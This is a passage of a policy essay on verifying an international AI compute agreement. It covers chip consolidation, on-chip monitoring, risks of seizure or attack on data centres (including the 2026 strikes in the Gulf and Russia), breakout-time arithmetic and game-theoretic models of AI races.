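The United States and the Soviet Union argued over the number of inspections when they discussed banning all nuclear tests in early 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, while Washington wanted seven. The two governments never settled this or their disagreement about procedures, so the Partial Test Ban Treaty of that year did not ban underground tests.

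Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, thinks both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept. Scientists could estimate what their instruments would miss, but they could not decide how much risk was tolerable. Opponents of a ban emphasised that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Supporters replied that it would be difficult to carry out and that getting caught would be dangerous.

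Small clusters could play the same role in negotiations over AI. If inspectors can find sites with 1,000 chips, a critic can ask whether they can find sites with 100, and then whether they can find a hundred clusters of 100 that work together. Some of these objections would be serious, but others would come from people who did not want an agreement at any level of verification.

Consolidation would reduce false alarms. Lawful small AI sites would confuse inspectors much as earthquakes confused seismologists looking for nuclear tests, because each would look like a possible violation until someone checked the register. If all the lawful AI chips were at 20 sites, a suspicious building elsewhere could not be explained as a lawful AI site. But the many ordinary data centres without AI chips would still cause false alarms.

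The CFE governments answered the same question by aiming for what SIPRI calls "adequate" verification. They wanted to discover militarily significant violations early enough to respond, and accepted that they could not track every weapon. This saved money, but it suited a period when trust between the two sides was growing. The parties to an AI agreement would have to define a significant violation before they could decide how many inspectors they needed. If they cared only about secret clusters of 10,000 chips or more, satellites and intelligence services might be enough. If they wanted to find every cluster of more than 16 chips, the search could cost more than all the other work combined.

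### Monitoring built into the chip

If chips could securely report to inspectors roughly where they were and how much they had computed, an agreement could leave them at thousands of sites.

Scher and Thiergart describe a way for a chip to prove its approximate location. Servers in known places send it a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the servers measure how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Replies to several servers would narrow the area further. Anyone who extracted the secret key could use it in another device to make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

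A chip could also count its own operations. H100s already have counters that do this, but they are for finding faults, and an owner can reach them through the chip's basic software. Ansari considers them the weakest option against a hostile owner. One alternative is to scatter 10,000 tiny security circuits across the chip, each able to disable the chip once it has used up its allowance. They would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. Another is to put a separate processor in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip and route all instructions and data through that processor. This would be easier to protect, but nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the chip down.

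Ansari's April 2026 paper rates the readiness of 20 monitoring and enforcement methods on a four-point scale. The table gives the ratings for four methods that could support or replace inspections.

| Method | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies' records of chip use | Usable now |
| Power monitoring | Usable now for rough detection; needs engineering work to identify AI |
| Software that recognises training | Usable now with cooperative operators; needs engineering work to resist evasion |
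| Counters built into the chip | Requires research and development |

The last rating means the method is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need between 18 months and 4 years to develop it, followed by another 4 years before enough chips had it. If work began in January 2027, counters would be widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. MIRI's estimate of two to five years covers only development. Both estimates seem to come from the same 2024 study, so their similarity doesn't independently confirm either one.

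Adding a device to existing chips could be quicker. Scher and Thiergart think companies could design and test one version in less than two years, and MIRI thinks retrofitting could take one to two years if governments were already tracking the chips. Technicians would have to reach the hardware, which would be much easier at 20 sites than at 2,000. An agreement could therefore begin by consolidating the chips and let them move out again once they had reliable monitoring.

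On-chip monitoring would move some of the verification work from data centres to factories. Aarne and Petrie want cameras at every plant involved in production, along with representatives of the main groups of states. They also suggest testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If a manufacturer had tampered with 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of them, but if it had tampered with only 100, the chance would be about 10 per cent. They would add safeguards such as assigning devices to customers at random, so that nobody could be sure of receiving the compromised ones.

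There would be fewer factories than data centres, so this could still be cheaper than watching thousands of sites. But Aarne and Petrie would also keep a register of older AI chips that lack the device, and they expect intelligence agencies to look for unregistered ones. A hidden chip without the device would not report anything, so the search would be needed no matter where the declared chips were.

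### What inspectors would learn

Verification can also expose secrets. Daley draws on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare partly because the access needed to prove compliance can reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a war. To check whether a training run stayed below a limit, inspectors might ask about the chips, the links between them, the network traffic and the work the chips are doing. Daley warns that inspectors could also learn how quickly a state can mobilise its compute, which facilities do national-security work, and how a leading laboratory organises its training.

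Inspectors at one large site might learn more than those at many small ones. Suppose 100 companies and agencies each have 1,000 chips in separate buildings. Someone who inspects one building learns about one owner. If all the owners moved their chips to a single site, a resident inspector could compare deliveries and breakdowns across all 100.

The CFE negotiators faced a similar problem with bases that several units shared. Inspectors checking one unit could enter the whole base except areas that belonged only to other units. The host could also name sensitive points and delay, limit or refuse access to them. The operator of a shared data centre could likewise give each owner a separate hall and keep inspectors out of halls they had no reason to enter. But the owners would probably share power, cooling and network rooms, and equipment there could show how heavily each owner was using its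 computers.

Many sites create a different risk, because more foreigners need access. A government could vet 200 foreign inspectors fairly thoroughly, but 20,000 would give an intelligence service a hundred times as many chances to place a spy. The CFE Treaty let each state propose no more than 400 inspectors at a time and gave the other states 30 days to review the names. Staff turnover would add to the risk, because companies would want to hire former AI inspectors who had inspected their competitors. The OPCW, for example, does not let its inspectors stay longer than seven years.

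Remote monitoring would reduce the number of visitors but would still reveal a lot. Daley points out that a series of summary reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially when combined with satellite images, power data and job advertisements. If one organisation collected the reports from 2,000 small sites, its staff might learn as much as a resident inspector at a large site. Better AI could also extract more from old data, so a government would have to consider what its rivals might learn from that data years later.

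These fears could make agreement harder even as monitoring improves. A government worried about spying would release less information. Its rival would then be less certain of its compliance, and the rival's domestic critics would demand more access. Daley wants systems that separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state check what data inspectors have kept. Recent research has measured and reduced leaks of other information in six limited tasks, but he considers it conjecture that these methods could work against a hostile state. Even a perfect system would not hide the locations of declared sites, which a rival could use to choose targets.

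## Who could seize or destroy the sites

A rival could attack the declared sites, the state where a site stands could seize it, and the people who run it could use it for their own purposes. Gathering chips into fewer sites affects these dangers differently than dividing the chips among states.

| Threat | Fewer, larger sites | Chips divided among several states |
|---|---|---|
| The host state takes over | Same share of the world's compute, but a faster takeover | Smaller share for each host, but more hosts that might try |
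| The operator or governing body misuses a site | More chips under each manager | Fewer chips under each manager, unless one body runs every site |
| An outsider attacks | Fewer targets to hit, and fewer to defend | A war in one region leaves chips elsewhere untouched |
| An outsider steals a model | Fewer places to guard | More copies to guard, if every site has one |

A host state may be able to exert control over a data centre without sending soldiers. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), governments may have legal powers to make a company disclose data or change how it operates. A host can also gain influence without using those powers, because moving a data centre is expensive for the foreign companies that depend on it.

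Under the MIRI draft, each state would keep its chips on its own soil, so a government would take over the sites by expelling the inspectors and ignoring the limits. The number of sites would hardly affect how much compute it had after breaking the agreement. If the United States held 72 per cent of the world's compute, it would still have 72 per cent whether the chips were at 20 sites or 2,000. But with 20 sites, it would have fewer buildings to secure, and its chips would already be in large clusters.

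An invading state could also take control of a site. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, note that companies are building AI data centres in southern Taiwan, away from the capital. They think a Chinese invasion force might try to capture those sites intact, and that Russia might seize data centres in northern Europe during a war with NATO. They consider a direct Chinese attack on Johor, Malaysia, unlikely, but think China could use diplomatic pressure to deny American firms access to their data centres there. Negotiators who chose host states to balance one another would therefore have to consider whether each could keep its site in a war.

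Thieves may want a finished model more than the chips. Suppose they had a 2 per cent chance each year of copying the model from any one site. If four sites each had a complete copy, the chance of at least one theft would be about 8 per cent a year, and with twenty sites it would be about 33 per cent. A thief would still need chips to run the model at scale, so theft matters most when the thief is a state with its own data centres.

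### How soon a seized site would give an advantage

Breakout time depends on how many chips the violator has and how large a training run it needs. The MIRI draft assumes 8-bit arithmetic at half of full speed, which gives each H100-equivalent about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. A run of F FLOP on N H100-equivalents therefore takes

T = F / (N × 0.99 × 10¹⁵) seconds.

| H100-equivalents seized | 10²⁴ FLOP (the draft's limit) | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (largest runs of late 2025) | 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP (a hundred times larger) |
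|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 58 days | 16 years |
| 1,000,000 | 17 minutes | 6 days | 19 months |
| 5,000,000 | 3 minutes | 28 hours | 4 months |

A government that barely exceeded the draft's limit would gain little, because dozens of existing models took more computation to train. Even matching the largest runs of late 2025 might only produce a model similar to those other countries were already using. Nobody knows how large a run would give a decisive advantage. If that took 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a government would need about 1.6 million chips to finish within a year.

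Under the present division of compute, the United States could complete a large training run much faster than China. If it held 72 per cent of the 15 million H100-equivalents that existed in January 2026 and used them all for one run, it could reach 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 54 days. China, with 10 per cent, would need about 13 months.

A government that seized a site could also benefit without training any models. The draft lets people keep using existing models, so the government could use those for hacking or AI research the same day.

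However, the calculation leaves out practical delays. The new managers might have to replace the slow cables that the draft would use to prevent large training runs, and the operator's staff might leave or erase the software. If solving these problems took 60 days, the time to reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would rise from 58 days to 118 with 100,000 chips, and from 6 to 66 with a million. At a very large site, these obstacles would account for most of the breakout time, so it would be worth making them hard to undo.

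The consultants who proposed international nuclear plants in 1946 expected other governments to have a year or more to respond after a seizure. They would have less time after the seizure of a working data centre, unless the violator needed a training run far larger than any so far. But a takeover would still be hard to disguise, and the other hosts would still have similar sites, which they could use as quickly as the violator used its own. A partner with the same number of chips would finish a week after the violator if it started a week later. If it debated for two months first, the violator's 58-day run would end before its own began.

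### What the other states would have left

If a state has a share s of the world's compute and breaks the agreement, its advantage over everyone else combined is s / (1 − s).

| Share of the state that breaks the agreement | Its compute against everyone else's |
|---|---|
| 75% | 3 to 1 |
| One half | 1 to 1 |
| One third | 1 to 2 |
| One quarter | 1 to 3 |
| One fifth | 1 to 4 |

A state with 75 per cent of the computing power could outcompute all the others combined, while a state with 20 per cent would face others with four times as much in total. Smaller shares also give some protection against conspiracies. If two of five states with equal shares broke the agreement together, they would still have less computing power than the other three, whereas two of three such states would have twice as much as the third.

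These ratios hold only if nobody destroys the other states' chips. If the violator also destroyed a fraction d of their compute, the ratio would become s / [(1 − s)(1 − d)]. A state with one third of the total could match the others' remaining compute by destroying half of it, while a state with one fifth would have to destroy three-quarters. The number of sites affects how hard this would be, though it has little effect on how much a host can seize. Destroying half of the other states' compute would mean hitting two sites if it were divided equally among four, or 200 if it were divided equally among 400.

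An attack could also put an innocent state in breach of a share cap. If three states each held a third of the chips and one lost half of its share, the other two would each have 40 per cent of what remained. Unless the cap made an exception for attacks, those two would have to switch off chips just when they might need them.

### Misuse by the people in charge

A site's operator could break the agreement without any government's help. Its staff would know the inspectors' routine and could disguise a prohibited run as work for customers. Brookings lists insiders among the possible threats to AI data centres, and also covert access that would let someone manipulate the AI systems running there.

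The governing body could also be a danger. In the MIRI draft, the Executive Council appoints a Director-General to run the technical body for four years, renewable once, and can recall them at any time. The Director-General can change the training limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk, and the change lasts for 30 days unless the Council extends it. In 30 days, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete a training run of about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 250 times the draft's limit. A site with a million could complete a run about five times as large as the biggest runs of late 2025.

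Scher and colleagues probably intended this power for tightening the limits in an emergency, and either the United States or China could veto a change. But the draft doesn't restrict emergency changes to lowering the limits. Adding that restriction would remove an obvious way to abuse the power, with almost no downside.

The Council itself is harder to guard against. Its two initial members, the United States and China, would pay for the technical body and could invite other states to discussions without giving them a vote. If the two agreed to raise the limits for themselves, the agreement's other members would have no formal way to stop them, even though those members' chips would already be monitored. The main protection would be the two countries' distrust of each other. That protection would weaken if they became friendlier, yet the agreement depends on their cooperation.

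Spreading a jointly owned project across four countries would similarly offer little protection if one office controlled every site and held all the passwords. The owners could instead give separate passwords to groups of staff appointed by different states, and require every group to approve each large run. This would make secret misuse harder, but it would also let any group block lawful work, including a response to a violation elsewhere. The parties could reduce this problem by requiring broad consent to start a large run but letting any one group stop it.

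### The attacks of 2026

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran retaliated against Israel and the Gulf states that host American bases. On 1 March, its drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Another drone came down near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute, which advises data centre operators, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud company.

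The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire-suppression systems damaged them further. AWS divides each of its regions into at least three separate zones so that customers can keep running if one fails, but two of the three Emirati zones went offline. Banks and payment platforms lost services. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) described the disruption in the first days as limited and local, though Amazon was already warning of a long recovery.

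In April, damage to a second zone in Bahrain took the whole region offline. On 15 September, AWS said it could not recover anything that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). Most customers had already moved elsewhere. AWS said the damage in Bahrain had exceeded what its multi-zone services could withstand, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Zones in one region are no more than 100 kilometres apart, which is enough to keep a fire or a power cut from affecting all of them, but one war can easily reach them all.

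Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Iran did not choose its targets for anything they had done with AI. About a month after the first strikes, another attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai, and Iran declared eighteen large technology companies legitimate targets.

In October, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres owned by Yandex, a Russian technology company, in retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres. This was a closer parallel to an attack on a declared AI site. Mint's *Decoded* reports that the sites housed supercomputers with Nvidia's A100 chips, which Russia would struggle to replace because of export restrictions. Two of the supercomputers were at Sasovo, where the strike caused a fire and stopped operations, according to Police1's *Protecting America's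 data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*.

A Russian attack destroyed the Kyiv data centre of MiroHost, a Ukrainian web-hosting company, on 23 September, but MiroHost's customers fared much better than the AWS customers who had stored data only in Bahrain. Stokel-Walker reports in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів*, the Ukrainian version of an article for Scientific American, that only about one MiroHost customer in twenty was affected. The company had reserved computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. This is good evidence for spreading a service across borders, but web hosting needs far less hardware than AI training. An AI project would have to leave many expensive chips idle to get the same protection, or else accept a large loss of compute after an attack.

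Analysts draw different conclusions about where to build. Brookings wants governments to decide what work can safely go to which countries, and warns that no deal with a host state can guarantee a site's physical safety. This is a serious problem for jointly owned sites, because a host that promises to leave a site alone can't promise that its neighbours will do the same. Vogt and Kollars think borders give data centres in large countries such as the United States and China some protection from all but the most aggressive attacks. On that view, the safest hosts would be the two states that already have the most chips, but a balance of power would require moving chips elsewhere.

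The United Arab Emirates may spread out its planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in response to Iranian attacks. The campus was originally planned for a single site of 26 square kilometres in Abu Dhabi. Four people familiar with the project said it would now probably become a network of data centres across the country, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Officials were also considering air defences, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned. The network would be harder for Iran to destroy, but all of it would still be in one host state.

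### Whether sites should be easy to destroy

Supporters of consolidation see some vulnerability as useful. Scher and colleagues describe the threat to disable a violator's chips as deterrence by denial, which discourages a breach by making it likely to fail rather than by threatening punishment afterwards. In the version of their draft on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, they say more bluntly that consolidation would make chips easier to destroy. Neither version requires sites to be far from cities, because they think other states could probably shut the sites down without much harm to people nearby. Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which relies on threats of sabotage, prefer remote sites.

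The attacks of 2026 show that an attacker can stop a data centre without a large air force. Hitting the cooling or power supply can be enough, even if the servers stay intact. Repairs can be slow, since large transformers now take more than two years to arrive and sometimes more than four, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk*. But Brookings notes that Nvidia's H100s are small enough to smuggle, so a government might move the surviving servers to another site. Enforcing the agreement would therefore also require a search for the chips after the attack.

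Critics can point out that none of the attackers in 2026 was enforcing an agreement. Iran and Ukraine were retaliating in wars that had other causes. A site that the parties could easily disable after a breach would be just as exposed to a terrorist group or a neighbour with a grievance, even if its owners had done nothing wrong.

Vulnerable sites could also encourage a first strike. Suppose two rivals each have a million H100-equivalents, divided equally among ten sites. If one destroys eight of the other's sites, it gains a 5 to 1 advantage and can match the largest training runs of late 2025 within six days. Both governments would know this, so in a crisis each might attack for fear that the other was about to. If each had 100 sites, destroying eight would put the attacker only about 9 per cent ahead. Relying on a few vulnerable sites would therefore make an agreement easier to enforce,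 but would increase the danger when relations were bad.

Bunkers would help protect the chips at the Emirati campus from Iranian drones, but they would also make it harder for governments to stop someone who had seized the chips from using them. The campus's first 200 megawatts, due to start operating this year, could power about 140,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each. Whoever seized that many could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 41 days.

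One possible solution is to make the chips easy to switch off and the building hard to destroy. If each chip needed a weekly operating licence, as in the proposed mutual veto, a host that expelled the inspectors would still have a well-protected building, but its chips would soon stop working. The device enforcing the licence would have to resist tampering by a government with plenty of time and skilled engineers, and existing chips have no such device.

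Until they do, a reasonable compromise would be to protect sites against small attacks but not against the heavier weapons of major powers. Operators can put screens around generators and cooling equipment, hang nets to obstruct aerial surveillance, and install radar and cameras to detect drones. These measures would do little against a large, sustained swarm of drones, and Brookings doubts that even air defences would reliably stop one. The compromise also would not solve the first-strike problem between the United States and China, since each could still destroy the other's sites.

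### Hiding missiles and counting them

American planners faced a similar conflict in the 1970s. The Soviet Union knew where American missile silos were, and the planners feared that accurate Soviet missiles could destroy the missiles inside. Hiding the missiles would protect them, but the SALT II treaty of 1979 limited missile launchers, and each side used satellites to count the other side's launchers.

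In September 1979, President Carter approved a plan for the Air Force to move 200 new MX missiles among 4,600 shelters in the deserts of Nevada and Utah, with 23 shelters for each missile. Soviet planners could see every shelter but would not know which one in each group held the missile. To be sure of destroying a single MX, which carried ten warheads, they would have to use at least 23 warheads of their own.

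The Air Force also had to show that it was not hiding extra missiles in the other shelters. It planned to assemble the missiles where satellites could see them, and to put one into each closed group of shelters. The shelters would have removable roof panels, so that the Soviet Union could periodically check by satellite that each group held only one missile. Crews would then close the panels and shuffle the missile again, so the Soviet Union would know how many missiles there were but not which shelters held them.

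The plan would have worked only if the number of Soviet warheads stayed limited. Without a treaty, the Soviet Union could have built enough warheads to hit every shelter. Many people in Nevada and Utah also objected to the land and water the shelters would take. President Reagan abandoned the shelters in 1981, and the Air Force eventually put 50 MX missiles into existing silos, where they were easy to count and target.

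AI chips would be harder than missiles to hide by moving them between sites. A cluster of 100,000 H100s fills about 12,500 servers and needs power and cooling wherever it goes. A state could build ten halls and use only three, but satellites would detect the heat from the ones that were running. Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were computing, whereas they only had to count missiles in their shelters.

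Chips that report their own location could come closer to the MX idea. Timing a chip's replies to servers can show roughly which part of the world it is in, but not precisely enough to aim a missile. If the chip could also prove what it had computed, inspectors might verify a state's compute without learning the address of every site. Using more servers could narrow the location further, so inspectors would have to refrain from doing that. The technology is still years away.

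Governments could also exchange lists of sites and promise not to attack them. India and Pakistan have given each other lists of their nuclear facilities every January since 1992, under an agreement that forbids attacks on those facilities. An AI agreement that copied this rule would need an exception for a site that a government was using for a prohibited run, and a procedure for deciding when the exception applied. If the site held a million chips, the parties might have less than a week to decide.

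## Which arrangement would slow a race

A share cap and consolidation would each slow a race by removing a different fear. Supporters of a cap worry that a state with far more chips than its rivals could use AI to speed up its AI research and so gain lasting dominance. Supporters of consolidation worry more about secret projects. Scher and colleagues say "a key aim" of their draft agreement is assurance that nobody is running one.

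### Whether a lead in compute compounds

More chips clearly help a state train better models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows 2.7-fold. If two states had the same algorithms but one used seven times as much compute, its model would therefore score about 13 points higher. That is most of the 16-point gap between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8.

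A lead compounds if it also produces further gains. Better AI can help researchers find more efficient algorithms, which then produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this loop could make progress accelerate without any growth in compute or staff. In their model it does if

return to research × extra research effort per index point × index points per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1.

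They set the return to research at about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They assume that better algorithms help as much as more compute, so they use 6.5 again for the last term. The loop would therefore sustain itself if each extra point raised research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research more than about 15 per cent more productive.

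Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the recent figure is about 9 per cent a point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, nobody had shown conclusively that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers rated themselves four times as productive with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' rating is very likely too high.

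Even below the threshold, a small lead would grow for a while. At 9 per cent, the three terms multiply to 0.59. A 1 per cent improvement in algorithms would lead to a further 0.59 per cent, then 0.34 per cent, and so on, for a total of about 2.4 per cent. A state that kept its methods secret could more than double its lead before it levelled off, whereas above the threshold the lead would keep growing.

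AI's effect on research seems to be growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged very-high-effort code on about 8 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 per cent a year earlier. But Cunningham and colleagues also cite tests by METR, a research group that evaluates AI, in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements quickly but made little progress after the first few thousand dollars of spending, while returns on human work fell much more slowly.

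Governments may not notice when AI research passes the threshold at which improvements start to amplify one another. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that this can happen before anyone sees progress accelerate, and that progress can also be rapid without this amplification.

Compute affects the loop in two other ways. A state with more chips can test more ideas. In 2024 only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute went into final training runs, and most of the rest went into experiments. Better models also bring in money to buy more chips. A share cap would limit both effects, which is the best argument for it. So far, though, the American lead in chips has not produced a runaway lead in models. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

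### Competition over algorithms

States with equal compute could still compete over algorithms. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that more efficient algorithms have the same effect as more chips. If one state's algorithms became three times as efficient every year and its rival's only twice as efficient, after five years the first would get 7.6 times as much out of the same chips, an advantage about as large as the present American lead over China in compute.

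Researchers disagree widely about how fast algorithms improve. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives one of the lowest estimates, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) repeats a range from a 2024 study. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold estimate in their calculation but also cite a tenfold one from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

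| Source | Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | Models of fixed size trained on a fixed amount of data |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2- to 6-fold | Compute needed for the same performance |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 3-fold | The main training stage |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | All stages of training |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | Models that matched earlier ones with less compute, 2023 to 2025 |

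MIRI measured how quickly the smallest amount of training compute used to reach a given level of ability fell. This is the pace at which followers catch up. It may be faster than progress at the frontier, because followers can copy published methods and train their models on a leading model's answers. If so, fast algorithmic progress partly helps whoever is behind, though it would help them much less if the leading state kept its best models and methods secret.

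A limit on compute could slow this competition by making experiments harder. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute behind the papers that introduced 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. Researchers limited to 8 H100s could still have developed about half of these innovations. The transformer needed only one machine with eight older and much slower chips. A quarter of the innovations took negligible compute, mostly because they carried out the same mathematics more efficiently.

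Barnett notes that papers leave out failed experiments and that developers often need more compute to confirm that an idea works at scale. The compute used to develop new ideas has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, a typical innovation in 2028 would take about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP. A strict limit might therefore slow research more than it would have in the past, but researchers short of compute would use it more carefully.

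*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, gives more reason to think that a limit on training would slow algorithmic progress. An earlier study estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations in small models and added others from published research, but these accounted for less than a hundredfold gain. Much of the rest appeared only in larger models, so developers would lose those gains if they could no longer train such models. Another explanation, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that researchers have concentrated on methods for large models because developers kept building them. Under a long-term limit, researchers might find methods that suit small models.

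Neither study suggests that a share cap would slow algorithmic progress much. If the United States cut its holdings to meet a one-third cap, it would still have about 2 million H100-equivalents at January 2026 levels, which is plenty for experiments. The MIRI draft would restrict experiments much more by limiting any training run to 10²⁴ FLOP. According to *The Closing Window*, governments would probably still need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

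### How quickly a race could resume

Inspectors who know where the chips are can reassure governments that no rival is secretly training a large model. That removes one reason to hurry, but negotiations over consolidation might first start a race for chips. *The Closing Window* warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips in advance. The MIRI draft would also give them a reason to build up their declared stocks, because each state would keep the share it had when the agreement began.

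The larger problem is that the chips would still work, so breakout time would be short for everyone. Aarne and Petrie call this a "compute overhang". They expect an extremely fast and dangerous race if an agreement that relied only on verification collapsed.

The overhang would grow if technology kept improving during the agreement. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that better chips, more spending on chips and better algorithms together multiply effective compute about tenfold a year. At that rate, states that stopped large training runs for three years but changed nothing else would return to the race with 1,000 times as much effective compute. If they had also stopped all progress in algorithms, the increase would be about 50-fold. If they had stopped adding chips as well, they would resume with the same effective compute as before. Restricting research and chip production would therefore make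 the agreement easier to enforce and its collapse less dangerous.

Chips that could run large training jobs only with the approval of several states would leave a much smaller overhang. However, a state that got around the controls could race while its rivals' chips were still restricted. Aarne and Petrie think this could give the cheating state a bigger advantage than it would have under an agreement based on inspections, where its rivals could respond as soon as they found out.

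### A model of a race already under way

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so any team can improve its chances by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

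Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1, and the team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0.

If every team knows how capable the others are, the most capable team wins, but it drops precautions when the second team is close behind. As long as μ is no larger than *e*, the chance of disaster is

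1 − μ / [*e* × (*n* + 1)].

With two teams and both μ and *e* equal to 1, this gives 1 − 1/3, or 67 per cent. With three teams it rises to 75 per cent. The table gives results for two sets of assumptions. In the second, teams are less hostile and capability matters more.

| Assumptions | What each team knows | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, μ = 1 | Nobody's capability | 50% | 67% | 80% |
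| | Its own capability | 67% | 75% | 83% |
| | Everyone's capability | 67% | 75% | 83% |
| *e* = 0.5, μ = 5 | Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Its own capability | 3.0% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| | Everyone's capability | 9.7% | 14% | 22% |

More teams usually make a disaster more likely, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal to winning. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams into joint projects to reduce their number (*n*) and building trust between them to reduce their enmity (*e*).

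An agreement based on inspections could make a later race riskier by giving rivals information about each other. In the second set of assumptions, the risk rises from 3 per cent to almost 10 per cent when two teams learn each other's capabilities. Governments would learn a good deal from a shared register of chips about how close their rivals were. The limits on training would stop them from acting on that knowledge while the agreement held, but if it collapsed, they would start racing with a much better idea of how many precautions they had to drop.

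### A model of whether an agreement holds

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the race has already begun. Aarne and Petrie ask whether two states with an agreement would start one. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1. If a state cheats and the agreement collapses, it receives *W* if it wins the race without a catastrophe, and nothing if it loses or a catastrophe occurs. With *d* as the chance of catastrophe in an unrestricted race and *p* as the first cheat's chance of winning, neither state gains by cheating if

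*W* × (1 − *d*) × *p* < 1.

In the paper's example, *W* is 1.5 and *d* is 10 per cent, so the agreement is stable as long as *p* is below 1/1.35, or 74 per cent. If *W* were 2, the limit would fall to 56 per cent. Cheating would never be worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe were high enough. The paper gives that threshold as 1/*W*, but its inequality implies 1 − 1/*W*, which is one third when *W* is 1.5.

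Consolidation would make an agreement more stable by lowering *p*. If inspectors discovered cheating quickly, the other side could respond before the cheater was far ahead, and the two sides' chances of winning would be more equal. But this works well only if they start with similar amounts of compute. If the United States kept its sevenfold lead over China and had an 80 per cent chance of winning by breaking the agreement first, cheating would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 1.08, which is more than cooperation. If a share cap reduced that chance to 60 per cent, cheating would be worth only 0.81.

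The same calculation explains why the leading state might refuse to sign. With an 80 per cent chance of winning, the United States would do better outside the agreement unless it thought a race was more dangerous. If it put the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent, racing would be worth 0.96, less than the agreement, and it should sign. China could also make cooperation more valuable by offering concessions, which in this example would have to be worth at least 8 per cent of the original agreement.

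In Aarne and Petrie's model, more equal states have less reason to start a race, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams with similar capabilities take more risks once they are racing. A share cap would therefore be most useful in an agreement that was likely to last. If the agreement failed, two evenly matched states might race more recklessly than a leader and a distant follower.

### Meeting a cap with cuts or with new chips

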